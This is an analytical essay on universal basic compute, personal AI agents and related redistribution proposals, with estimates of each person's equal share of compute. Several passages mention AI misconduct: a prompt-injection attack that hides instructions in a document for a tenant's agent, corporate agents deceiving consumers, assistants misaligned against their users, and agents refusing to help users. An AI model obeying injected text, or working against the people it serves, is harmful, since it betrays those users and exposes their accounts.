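# Universal Basic Compute and Personal AI Agents as Floors of Power

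## Compute, personal agents and the idea of a floor of power

Universal basic compute would guarantee every person a share of the computing power behind artificial intelligence, or a set amount of AI use. A related proposal would guarantee everyone a personal agent, an AI system that acts for one person, for example by negotiating, buying or filing paperwork. Some AI executives, researchers and governments support one or the other. They present the guarantee as a way to share the power that AI brings as well as the income.

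Such a guarantee may not give people power. The firms and officials they have to deal with may have far stronger AI systems, which a guaranteed minimum does not limit. A modest agent might help someone bargain and defend herself better than before, or it might just be a useful new service.

### Compute and tokens

Compute is the processing capacity, measured in chips, operations or running time, that developers use to train and run AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also includes the software and infrastructure that the chips need, and notes that the word can mean the chips alone or a number of calculations.

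Training a model and running it are different jobs. Training adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers its behaviour depends on, over billions or trillions of examples. The first stage of training uses the most computing power and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model is called inference. For example, when a person asks for a travel plan, the model produces one from what it learned in training.

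Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that one training run takes far more compute than one inference, but people use models so often that inference accounts for most of the total. The balance differs for a company at the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for serving users. Training is too expensive for individuals, so a guarantee of compute is a guarantee of inference unless people pool their shares on a huge scale.

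The amount of inference also affects the quality of the answers. Reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, solve harder problems when they have more compute at the time of use. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, the same model scored substantially better on competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions when it had longer to work. So two people with the same model can get different results if one can afford to run it for longer.

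Providers usually meter and price this use in tokens, units of text roughly the length of a short word or part of one. Many companies charge per token to account for the compute behind each answer, which is why Sastry and colleagues describe compute as the de facto currency of access to large language models. An allowance of a million tokens means little without knowing which model produces them, because tokens from a larger model typically cost more and are of higher quality. A user can sometimes close the gap by having a smaller model generate many candidate answers and then choosing among them.

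### What turns a model into an agent

A model on its own takes an input and returns an output. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software called scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model tools, such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer, and lets the system plan a step, take it, look at the result and plan again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act, with direct effects on their surroundings and on the systems they connect to.

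There is no agreed definition beyond that. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, needed a working rule to decide which 30 products to document, and they set four conditions:

- The system does most of its tasks independently, though it may still rely on the user for critical decisions.
- It accepts a high-level goal and can reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions.
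- It can choose its tools and has write access to a computer, so it can change things (submit a form, say) as well as read them.
- It copes with vague instructions and with tasks that are new to it.

For a personal agent, the third condition depends on accounts and permission as much as on software. Even a very capable model can only give advice if it has no accounts and no authority to act. An agent that contests a phone bill, for example, needs the customer's login, her correspondence and some authority to accept a settlement. Each of these also lets the agent do damage. Casper and colleagues' ten principles for managing agents begin with least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

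Agents also use up an allowance faster than chatbots do. Every turn of an agent's loop consumes tokens, including the turns that correct earlier mistakes. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes agent work as inherently far more token-intensive than ordinary calls to a model. An allowance that easily covers conversation could therefore be too small for an agent handling a month-long dispute with an insurer.

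### Why compute can be rationed

To distribute something in equal shares, a government must be able to find it, count it and stop people from taking more than their share. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute meets these conditions better than the other inputs to AI. It is detectable, because large-scale AI runs on specialised chips in data centres that draw as much power as a town. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it. It is quantifiable, because chips can be counted and their speed measured. Very few firms supply it. In 2024, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML produced.

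Compute is also rival in use, meaning that while one person's job occupies a chip's capacity, nobody else can use that capacity. By contrast, anyone can copy published data and algorithms at almost no cost. The same is true of an open-weight model, one whose parameters its developer has published, but everybody who wants to run it still needs hardware.

Ownership of that hardware is heavily concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the AI compute it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share of all compute sold since 2022 at around 25%. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop some of the best-known models, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. A state that promised its citizens compute would therefore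 have to build its own or bargain with a few owners, and might need a separate agreement with the firms whose models people want to run.

The case for rationing needs three qualifications. First, Sastry and colleagues discuss allocating compute to countries, universities, startups and nonprofits, so a share for each individual extends their argument and has its own administrative problems. Second, measurement is less exact than a count of chips suggests. Epoch AI converts different chips into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100, by comparing peak speeds, and warns that real usefulness depends on the workload. Third, better algorithms and hardware steadily lower the compute needed for any given capability, so a fixed share of compute will do more each year but may not improve its holder's position relative to others.

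### Three ways in which access to agents can be unequal

People want compute as an input to a capable agent. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) uses its title for the disparities in power and outcomes that may follow from unequal access to agents and from differences in the quality and number of agents people have. Its framework has three dimensions.

Availability is whether a person can use even one agent. It depends on structural conditions (whether an agent is on sale and legal, and whether the infrastructure exists) and on what Sharp and colleagues call accessibility, which covers price, language, usability and digital skill. Access to a model does not guarantee availability, because good scaffolding is still new, complex and controlled by a few providers.

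Quality covers the agent's core intelligence, speed, reliability, use of tools and disposition, meaning behavioural tendencies such as aggressiveness in a negotiation. These can vary independently. For example, cheaper inference may spread intelligence widely while the companies that control databases and payment systems still decide which agents may connect to them. Sharp and colleagues expect core intelligence and tool use to matter most. Open-weight models narrow the gap in core intelligence. Casper and colleagues report estimates that place them 3 to 12 months behind frontier models on common benchmarks.

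Quantity is how many agents a person or firm can run at once. Sharp and colleagues cite experiments in which performance on complex tasks rose with the number of agents, and rose more on harder tasks. Several limited agents can outperform one better agent, especially if they draw on different models and tools. The returns from adding agents can fall sharply when they are near copies of each other. Quantity is still a problem for any scheme that equalises only quality, because even if everyone had the same model, a firm could buy an advantage by running a thousand varied instances of it.

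The earlier *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a form of unequal access that fits poorly into these dimensions, because an agent could be free, fast and clever and still serve somebody other than its user. Besides people with no assistant or an inferior one, the paper considers people whose assistant is actively bad for them because it is misaligned or punitive.

### Delegates and tools

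Sharp and colleagues claim that agents change the old problem of unequal access to technology because they act as delegates, whereas earlier technologies were tools. First, they argue, a user can run many agents, which resembles directing a workforce more than owning a better tool. Second, agents can compete directly with one another, negotiating, bidding and planning for their users at machine speed in contests that used to depend on people.

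Both features have some precedent. Wealthy people and large firms have always hired staff and lawyers, and Sharp and colleagues note that societies tolerate large disparities in access to legal and financial advice. Pricing algorithms already compete with each other. Agents are more general and easier to multiply, so a firm can put more of them on a dispute without recruiting anybody. The argument is plausible but mostly conceptual so far, and its proponents acknowledge that automated negotiation and delegation at scale remain largely unmeasured. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether inequality between agents is more troubling than existing kinds of inequality, and says that agents could greatly reduce the power online platforms have over their users.

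The point about competition matters most for a guaranteed minimum. A dictionary is just as useful after a neighbour buys a better one, but an AI negotiator may be less useful if the other party has a better one. Economists call an advantage positional when its value depends on how a person's means compare with other people's, and a guaranteed minimum does not by itself change that comparison.

### Floors of power, floors of income and ceilings

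A floor of power is a guaranteed minimum capacity to secure one's interests when others oppose them, with no limit on how much more power others may have. The idea appears in Sharp and colleagues' account of universal basic agency, in which everyone is entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, "even if others can deploy more powerful or more numerous systems".

A floor of income instead guarantees money, which the recipient can spend on an AI subscription, a lawyer or rent. Many economists think this freedom makes cash the better way to redistribute, a point that Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote to their discussion of allocating compute. Advocates of a floor of power therefore need to show that an agent gives people something its cash value would not, perhaps because capable agents are not on sale to everyone, or because the benefit depends on everyone having one.

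A ceiling restricts what the strongest may hold. Legislators could cap the number or capability of agents that a firm may deploy, and Sastry and colleagues discuss physical limits on how many chips a buyer can link together. Sharp and colleagues warn that caps on agent power could constrain innovation. But a ceiling can limit the gap between the strongest and everyone else, which may keep growing under a floor. Suppose a guarantee makes every citizen's agent ten times as capable while the largest firms' systems become a hundred times as capable. The guarantee has plainly worked as a source of services, but whether it has worked as a floor of power depends on what a weaker agent can still achieve against a much stronger one.

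### Consumption, bargaining and defence

A guaranteed agent can help its holder in three separate ways, and each needs its own test. To see how they differ, suppose a landlord with several thousand flats keeps a departing tenant's $1,500 deposit, citing damage that the tenant denies.

The test of consumption is whether the tenant gets useful services. Her agent explains the lease, translates the landlord's notice, drafts a reply and finds her a cheaper moving company. These services make her better off even if the landlord never answers. This gain is the easiest to provide because nobody is working against it.

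Bargaining capacity means that she gets better terms from a party that would rather not give them. It is measured by how much of the $1,500 she recovers, not by the quality of her letter. Suppose tenants in her position used to recover $600 on average. If the landlord uses its own agents to contest each of a wave of well-drafted letters, the average may stay at $600, and the guarantee will have produced letters without improving tenants' bargaining capacity. If her agent can assemble dated photographs and file a court claim at almost no cost, the landlord may prefer to settle for $1,200. The comparison has to assume that the landlord will use its own systems too.

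Defensive capacity is the ability to detect and resist deception, intrusion or pressure. The landlord's agent might invent a repair invoice, announce a false deadline, or bury a waiver on page nine of a settlement. Sharp and colleagues expect corporate agents to spread such manipulative practices at a scale and speed that no human sales operation could match, but also expect consumer agents to counter some of them by flagging deceptive pricing. An attacker can also target the tenant's own agent by hiding instructions in a document for it to read and follow, a technique known as prompt injection. A tenant who has given her agent access to her email and authority to settle has more to lose from such an attack than a tenant with no agent, so the guarantee could weaken her defences even while improving her services.

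Success on one test does not guarantee success on another. An agent that spots the invented invoice has protected the tenant from a lie, but she may still not get her deposit back.

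## What the proposals would give each person

Whether a guaranteed share of AI could help the tenant recover her deposit depends partly on what she would legally hold. Lawyers often describe property as a bundle of separate rights, and the people who propose to share out AI would hand over different parts of the bundle. Five rights matter for comparing them:

- Use: she can run an AI system for her own purposes.
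- Resale: she can sell her allotment for money.
- Pooling: she can combine it with other people's, so that a tenants' union could run a bigger job than any member could alone.
- Ownership: she has a lasting claim on hardware, on companies or on their income, as opposed to an amount that she uses up.
- Control: she decides how the system behaves and whom it serves, and the supplier cannot change or withdraw it against her will.

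Few of the proposals are draft laws. Some are a minute or two of a podcast, and the speaker's words are the only evidence of what he would give people.

### A slice of GPT-7

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came to universal basic compute through his interest in universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. He had helped fund a trial of such payments, which cost $14 million according to JBizNews' *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income*. TechSpot reported that more than 3,000 people took part and received between $50 and $1,000 a month.

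On the All-In podcast in May 2024, Altman said he became interested in giving people cash in 2016, when he also began to think seriously about AI and what it might do to jobs and the social contract (Swell AI, *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*). He disliked how government had handled most policies for the poor and believed that people would make good decisions if they simply had money. But having seen how AI was developing, he wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute". Everybody would get a slice of the compute of GPT-7, a model that did not yet exist. They could use their slice, resell it, or donate it to somebody for cancer research.

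This version explicitly lets people use or resell their share. They could pool shares only by donating to the same project. It is less clear whether they would own anything. Altman said a recipient would "own like part of the productivity", but he described a share of one model's running capacity. Developers replace their models often, and he did not explain whether a slice of GPT-7 would become a slice of GPT-8.

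TechSpot noted that Altman never gave further details and doubted that many people would welcome compute in place of a monthly payment. The right to resell partly answers that objection, because anyone who prefers cash can sell. But it also weakens the case for handing out compute, because a person who sells her slice trades a floor of power for a floor of income, and the most likely buyers are firms that already run AI on a large scale.

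Giving each person an equal share also requires a way to stop people from claiming twice. TechSpot linked the idea to Worldcoin, another of Altman's projects, which identifies people by scanning their irises and gives them access to a digital currency. Several governments had suspended Worldcoin over privacy concerns, and TechSpot expected a compute scheme to face similar scrutiny, especially if OpenAI controlled it.

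### The compute budget

Altman returned to the idea in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, this time worrying that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and might need early intervention. (If employers can run AI in place of staff, workers lose leverage as well as wages.) He was open to "strange-sounding ideas", including a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. As an alternative, he suggested continuing to drive down the cost of intelligence.

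Relying on low prices instead of a budget would leave people with a weaker right. A person can demand a budget from whoever owes it to her, whereas a supplier can raise a low price or refuse to serve her. Altman relies on price because he estimates that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost ten cents in three years. This would be very good for anyone who wants the task done, but its effect on the balance between capital and labour is less clear, since the price falls for employers too.

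Altman also writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so every tenfold increase in resources adds the same increment. On that premise, a firm that spends 1,000 times as much as an ordinary user gets a system only three increments better, which is encouraging for a modest floor. But he describes the value of linearly increasing intelligence as super-exponential. If each increment multiplied value by exactly ten, the firm would get 1,000 times the value, in proportion to its spending. With super-exponential growth, the multiplier keeps rising, so at some point the firm would get a more than proportional return.

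Altman makes this last claim to explain why investment will continue. It concerns value to society, which may have little to do with what one party can extract from another, so the two claims do not show how much a small budget is worth in a dispute. They do suggest that people could benefit very unequally from AI even if it were cheap for everyone.

Altman also wrote in the essay that he and others expected to need to give people more control over the technology than before, including by open-sourcing more of it, even if that made it somewhat less safe. The other likely path he could see was authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance. Unlike a budget or a low price, an open-weight model gives its user a copy that the developer cannot take back once she has downloaded it.

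### Equal tokens as "universal basic wealth"

Altman gave his most detailed version in July 2025, on episode *#599* of *This Past Weekend*, the comedian Theo Von's podcast. Von asked how most people would survive financially if a few people owned the AI companies.

Altman guessed at two possible outcomes. OpenAI might put a model such as GPT-7 into everyone's ChatGPT for free, and access alone might make people richer, even though they did not own the cluster of linked chips that runs the model. Or the most valuable results, such as new cures and new kinds of energy, might mainly enrich the cluster's owners, in which case he thought society would quickly demand a new way of sharing.

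He no longer thought that a cheque would be enough. He told Von that people need agency and a voice in governing the future. He would want an ownership share in whatever the AI creates, so that he was taking part in something that would compound in value. He called this "universal basic wealth".

Altman then offered what he called a crazy idea, using numbers he said he was making up. If the world generated 20 quintillion tokens a year (a quintillion is a billion billion), 12 quintillion would go to the ordinary market and the world's 8 billion people would divide the other 8 quintillion equally. Each person would get 1 billion tokens, though Altman mistakenly said 1 trillion.

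The error affects estimates of what an allotment would buy, but the design does not depend on it. Altman would divide 40% of the world's tokens equally, a far larger intervention than a free tier of ChatGPT. The remaining 60% would still go to whoever could pay. Since people could sell their tokens, buyers could end up with much more than 60%, and nothing in the scheme would limit how much one firm could buy.

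Altman explicitly described pooling, imagining that he and Von might put their tokens together for a new art project. The same right would let ten thousand tenants of one landlord combine their allotments, which may give them more bargaining power than a single allotment could. Altman did not develop that possibility; his examples were creative, and he hoped that widely distributed human ingenuity would find other uses.

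Altman's proposal also falls short of the ownership he had just said he wanted, because tokens are used up. A person who spends her billion tokens by March has nothing left that can grow in value and has to wait for the next year's division. Her lasting asset is the promise of that division, which is only as reliable as the institution that makes it, and Altman did not name one. The tokens would also give her no vote on how companies train the models or what the models refuse to do, although he had spoken of a voice in governing the future.

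The scheme is also vague about model quality. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, describes it as a division of the world's compute capacity and treats tokens and compute as the same thing. But a supplier could deliver every promised token from a small model and keep its best system for paying customers.

### Collective ownership and the "Right to AI"

Altman later suggested, in a blog post calling for much more AI infrastructure, that people may come to regard AI as a fundamental human right, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman's vision for AI is huge*. But in March 2026 he told an infrastructure summit that intelligence would be a utility like electricity or water, and that people would "buy it from us on a meter", as Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit* records. He warned that a shortage might make AI so expensive that it went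 mainly to rich people. Metering gives a right of use to those who pay, so it is compatible with a human right to AI only if somebody else pays for those who cannot.

That spring he told *The Atlantic* that he believed in universal basic income less than he once had and was "much more interested" in collective ownership, JBizNews reported. According to Weeks, who writes a newsletter, he added that the ownership "could be in compute or in equities or something else".

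The choice between compute and equities matters a lot to the person at the bottom, because compute can run an agent for her, while equities (shares in companies) can pay her a dividend, which amounts to a floor of income. If "collective" ownership means that a public fund holds the assets for everyone, no individual can sell her part or use it in her own dispute, and her influence depends on whoever governs the fund. Compared with the slice of GPT-7, this version gives a person a firmer claim to ownership, but she might have no allotment of her own to use.

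OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes both a form of ownership and a form of access. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), its proposals include a public wealth fund, safety nets that start automatically and direct dividends for citizens from AI-driven growth. The paper also proposes a "Right to AI", on the principle that participation should not depend on access to the most powerful models.

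That principle can support two different policies. A government might take it to mean that a modest model is enough, which would guarantee each citizen a useful service but leave the gap between her agent and a corporation's unchanged. Or it might take it to mean that employers, courts and public offices must keep their procedures workable for people with weaker systems, which would address that gap to some extent.

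Critics attacked the paper immediately. Goldman (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that they saw its ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Put more mildly, their complaint is that the paper is marketing. Grand plans for sharing future wealth make a company look responsible and cost it little, and they can distract from rules that would bind it now.

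OpenAI has partly replied. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the OpenAI web page that introduces the paper, calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites others to challenge them. The Next Web reported that Altman also told the news site Axios that the paper was a starting point. OpenAI also announced research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, and by 9 June it had received more than 400 responses.

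This is a fair answer to the complaint that the ideas are unfinished. It does not answer the complaint about motive, because a company can invite comments on a public wealth fund without accepting any duty to pay into one. OpenAI also sells what people would have a right to, and it could gain a very large customer if governments bought an allotment for every citizen. The proposal could still be right, but this interest makes it important to know who would pay and who would choose the supplier.

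Weeks objects more generally to private schemes like this, arguing that compute credits from companies could replace democratic citizenship with "corporate dependency" and that real redistribution needs public legislation and progressive taxation. Her objection applies most strongly to an allotment that one company supplies and can alter, and less to a public wealth fund, which would need legislation anyway.

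### Free computing power for AI research

Yue Zhu's earlier proposal, *The Case for Universal Basic Computing Power* (2023), has a narrower purpose. It asks for free worldwide access to a set amount of computing power for AI research and development. Zhu wants the package to include current foundation models, training data, benchmarks and governance tools, because processing time alone is of little use to someone who has to build everything else. Zhu appeals to large platforms, open-source contributors and policymakers to provide this.

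This would let people help make AI as well as consume it. A student could adapt a model for a language that large companies neglect, and would have more say over how the system behaves than a ChatGPT subscriber has. But because the compute is restricted to research and development, people couldn't use it for most of what a personal agent does. The tenant could use her allotment to study how models read leases, but using it to fight her landlord would break the terms. Reselling the compute to an ordinary business would also defeat the purpose.

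### Universal basic agency

Universal basic agency would give each person access to a finished AI assistant rather than the computing power behind it. Sharp and colleagues present it as one promising idea within a research agenda and ground it in the work of John Rawls, the American political philosopher. Rawls used "primary goods" to mean things that citizens need whatever their plans in life, such as basic liberties, opportunities and income. Sharp and colleagues suggest that access to AI agents may belong on the list. An agent is useful for many different goals, such as starting a business or dealing with the tax office.

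If that is right, justice entitles people to an agent that is effective in practice, and offering one for sale is not enough.

Treating agents as primary goods may not justify guaranteeing each person only a "good enough" one. Under Rawls's difference principle, inequalities in income and wealth are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off, so guaranteeing everyone a sufficient level is not enough. If agents belong with income and wealth, a Rawlsian would have to ask whether the superior agents of large firms leave the poorest citizens better off than a more equal distribution would. They might, for example by making medicines cheaper, but this would have to be shown.

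A sufficiency standard faces a harder problem in politics. Rawls held that citizens with similar talent and motivation should have roughly equal chances of influencing government, whatever their wealth. Sharp and colleagues warn that well-resourced actors could use swarms of agents to overwhelm public consultations. Giving each citizen one competent agent would do little to restore equal influence if a company could submit ten thousand well-argued responses. In politics, Rawls's own theory seems to require something closer to parity, or a ceiling.

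Sharp and colleagues leave open whether a public agent run by the government or subsidised private agents would work better, and what quality would count as a meaningful baseline. They also caution that guaranteeing access through a single provider could lock people in and weaken competition, and that compulsory redistribution of compute could take resources away from large projects with substantial social benefits.

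Control is the weakest point in the idea as it stands. Sharp and colleagues ask how public agents could serve public rather than commercial interests, but an agent that serves the public interest may still refuse to help one citizen press a claim against the state. They also observe that people with few alternatives are likely to depend most on their agents, which exposes them to poor or interrupted service. A wealthy user whose agent fails can call her accountant, but for someone without that option, the right to keep a working agent may matter as much as the right to receive one.

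### Agents that answer to their users

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies will have less reason to invest in people once AI can do their work. They compare this to countries that live on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens. Part of their remedy is to spread AI widely, mainly so that ordinary people keep some control in the economy. In the near term, they want tools that make people more capable. In the longer term, they want developers to align AI directly to individual users.

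Drago and Laine demand that AI assistants be loyal to their users. An assistant aligned to its user would pursue that person's goals within the law, even where its maker or a government would prefer otherwise. Most token schemes leave out this right. A billion free tokens are of doubtful help in a dispute with a company if that company can instruct the agent. However, the proposal is less specific about how much compute each person would get, and user alignment alone would not give poor people the hardware to run a good model.

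Séb Krier's 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* proposes a baseline of agent services so that people without money can also have a personal agent bargain for them. The proposal draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that people with clear legal rights can settle conflicts such as a factory's noise by private agreement if bargaining takes no time, effort or money. In practice it takes a lot of these, particularly when thousands of neighbours each have a small stake. Krier argues that personal agents could make bargaining easy by negotiating on everyone's behalf.

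Krier wants the guarantee so that people can bargain, a purpose few of the other proposals share. What people gain from bargaining depends heavily on their legal rights. If residents have a right to quiet, their agents can ask the factory for compensation, but if the factory has a right to make noise, they can only offer to pay it to stop. Both outcomes may be efficient, but the residents are much richer if they hold the right.

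Meta's proposal has the largest company behind it and is the least like a right. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter of July 2025, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised to bring everyone an AI that helps them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with a future in which companies centrally direct superintelligence to automate all valuable work and people live on a dole from its output. He expected personal devices such as glasses, which capture what their wearer sees and hears, to become people's main computers.

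Zuckerberg's reasoning resembles Altman's claim that people want agency more than a cheque. But the letter describes a product and gives users no claim they could enforce against Meta. Users would direct their assistants from day to day, while the company decided what the assistants could do, what they cost and what happened to the data. Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it open-sourced, so people could not count on having their own copy of the model.

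### Universal basic capital

Universal basic capital would give every person a share of the income from capital, for example through shares in AI companies. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys several designs. Under Garman's plan, large firms would transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to the population. Korinek and Lockwood favour distributing equity in AI companies broadly before the gains arrive, partly as insurance, because nobody knows how large those gains will be or who will get them.

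Growiec and colleagues use a simple model to explain why ownership might matter more than access. They write output as Y = F(K, G(H, AI)), where K is physical capital (including chips and robots), H is human mental work, and AI is software. G combines human and artificial thinking, and F combines the result with physical capital. Physical capital and thinking complement each other, so a shortage of either limits production.

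As long as some essential tasks need people, human work stays scarce and earns a substantial share of income. If AI can do every essential task, thinking becomes abundant and the supply of machines limits production. Capital's share of income then approaches 100%, while the shares going to human work and AI software approach zero. Income inequality in that case depends almost entirely on who owns the chips and robots, unless taxes change the result.

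For the compute proposals, this implies that a claim on hardware could hold its value where a licence to use a model would not. An equal allotment of tokens falls between the two, because it gives its holder temporary use of other people's chips. But the result describes a long-run limit. Growiec and colleagues leave market structure unspecified, expect that the software share may rise sharply for a time, and assume that people keep AI under control. Their model is also about income, and does not cover whether a shareholder could win a dispute with her landlord.

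Growiec and colleagues hold that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate their holdings, because otherwise the policy would stop reducing inequality. Altman, in the versions he described on podcasts, treats the freedom to sell as an attraction. The argument against resale has some force for compute too, since a person in debt may sell her whole allotment every year. A yearly grant would at least give her a new one, whereas someone who sold a permanent share would lose it for good. But a ban on selling would leave people who have no use for AI with nothing of value.

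### The right to compute

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 has a similar name but a very different aim. It limits the state's power to restrict the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes. If a restriction infringes on fundamental rights to property and free expression, the government must show that the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

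Philosophers call this a negative right, because it requires the government not to interfere. Universal basic compute would be a positive right, because someone would have to provide the compute. Montana's law doesn't give residents without a computer anything to run an agent on, and its protection is most useful to people and companies that already have a lot of hardware. It could still help someone with a personal agent if a legislature tried to ban the software she relied on. It could also make a ceiling harder to impose, since a firm might invoke the law to challenge a limit on how many chips it may use.

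### The rights side by side

In the table, a dash means that the proposal does not settle the matter.

| Proposal | Use | Resell | Pool | Own | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice of GPT-7's compute (2024) | Yes | Yes | By donation | "Part of the productivity" | – |
| Compute budget (2025) | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Equal token allotment (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yearly tokens only | – |
| Collective ownership (2026) | – | – | Held jointly | Yes, in compute or equities | – |
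| OpenAI's "Right to AI" (2026) | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Universal basic computing power (2023) | For AI research and development | – | – | – | – |
| Universal basic agency | Yes, of sufficient quality | – | – | – | Left open |
| User-aligned AI (2025) | Yes | – | – | – | Yes, by the user |
| Baseline agent services (2025) | Yes, for bargaining | – | – | – | – |
| Personal superintelligence (2025) | As a Meta product | – | – | – | User directs, Meta supplies |
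| Universal basic capital | No | Growiec and colleagues advise against it | Possible through a fund | Yes, a share of capital income | – |
| Montana's right to compute (2025) | Protected, not provided | – | – | Protected, not provided | Limits state restrictions only |

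## How large an equal share of compute would be

Of these proposals, only Altman's token scheme specifies the size of each person's share, and he made the number up. Estimates of the world's AI hardware are now good enough to calculate a rough figure for an equal share.

### One thousandth of a chip

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s in peak speed had been sold by the end of 2025.

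Suppose governments set aside 40% of that total, the fraction in Altman's example, and divide it equally among 8 billion people:

20 million × 0.4 ÷ 8 billion = 0.001

Each person would get one thousandth of an H100, or a whole H100 for 86 seconds a day. The real share would probably be smaller, because new chips take time to install. Epoch AI's rough guess is that 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, which would cut the share to 69 seconds a day, and 12 million if it takes two, which would cut it to 52. The chip count is also uncertain, and in most of the ranges that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives, the top is about twice the bottom.

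Pooling shares helps, but even a large group would have little compute compared with a major AI company. Ten thousand tenants of one landlord would have ten H100s between them. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, equal to the shares of 1.7 billion people.

### What the slice could run

A provider serves many people from one rack of chips, so the slice is easier to judge in tokens than in seconds. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index. Those chips were roughly 40% of the world's supply, so the estimate fits the slice above.

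The estimate divides each request into two stages. First the chips process the whole input in parallel and store the results, at a rate limited by the speed of their arithmetic. Then they write the output one token at a time. For every token they must fetch the model's weights and the stored results from memory, so memory speed limits this stage. Kimi K2.6's weights alone take up 500 gigabytes, but fetching them once can serve hundreds of users at the same time. This is why a thousandth of a shared system is useful even though a thousandth of a private chip would not be. Longer inputs take more arithmetic and more memory, so the system can serve fewer users at once. Epoch AI adjusted its theoretical speeds to match 111 test runs on real hardware.

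The table shows the results divided by 8 billion. The last column assumes 35 tokens a second, Epoch AI's estimate of the slowest speed users find acceptable.

| Length of each request | World output per second | Output per person per day | Running time per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | 20 billion tokens | 216,000 tokens | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| 25,000 in, 1,000 out | 6 billion | 65,000 | 31 minutes |
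| 128,000 in, 1,000 out | 500 million | 5,400 | 2.6 minutes |

The top row is close to general chatbot use, and the middle row is close to an average request from a coding agent. The bottom row would suit an agent that must read a year of letters between a tenant and her landlord before each step. At 1,000 tokens a step, that agent could take about five steps a day. It could probably take more if it kept its earlier results in memory, since Epoch AI treats every request as new.

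An ordinary consumer may already have roughly this much compute. OpenAI has around a billion users and used about half of its 2025 compute to serve them. Half of its fleet at the end of that year comes to 0.0009 of an H100 per user, almost the same as the slice. Heavy users have far more. Some software engineers at Apple may use up to $300 of tokens a day, according to reports that Epoch AI cites. That would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, nearly 400 times one person's daily slice for the same kind of work.

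### What the slice is worth

The Apple figure also gives a retail price of about $12 per million output tokens, including the cost of input. In the middle row, a person would get about 2 million output tokens a month, worth $24, compared with $20 for a standard ChatGPT subscription.

The hardware is worth much less at wholesale prices. OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to media reports, and its fleet averaged very roughly a million H100-equivalents over the year, so it paid about $2 per H100-hour. A thousandth of an H100 provides 8.8 H100-hours a year, worth about $18.

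The same slice is worth $18 a year by one method and nearly $290 by the other. Some of the difference is the provider's other costs and profit. Epoch AI also models every rack as busy around the clock with well-matched requests, which no real fleet achieves, so the running times in the table are best read as upper limits.

### A billion tokens or a trillion

The table prices both the billion tokens that Altman's sum gave each person and the trillion he mentioned by mistake:

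| Price per million tokens | One billion tokens | One trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $0.07 (output of GPT-3.5's quality, October 2024) | $70 | $70,000 |
| $4 (Kimi K2.6 output, May 2026) | $4,000 | $4 million |
| $4 to $20 (Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026) | $4,000 to $20,000 | $4 million to $20 million |
| $30 (GPT-5.5 output, May 2026) | $30,000 | $30 million |

The figures in the right-hand column are unrealistic. Eight billion allotments at $4 million each would come to $32 quadrillion, about 300 times the world's annual economic output. Even at seven cents per million tokens, the total would be around five times world output. List prices apply to someone who buys a small part of what the market sells, and they could not hold if compute were handed out on this scale.

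A billion tokens each is a more realistic promise. Epoch AI reports an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together process 40 quadrillion input and output tokens a quarter. If 40% of a year's tokens were split equally among the public, each person would get 8 million. A billion each is 125 times as many, but the total has been growing about tenfold a year, and providers could supply this many in a little over two years if that growth continued. A trillion each would take three more years of the same growth.

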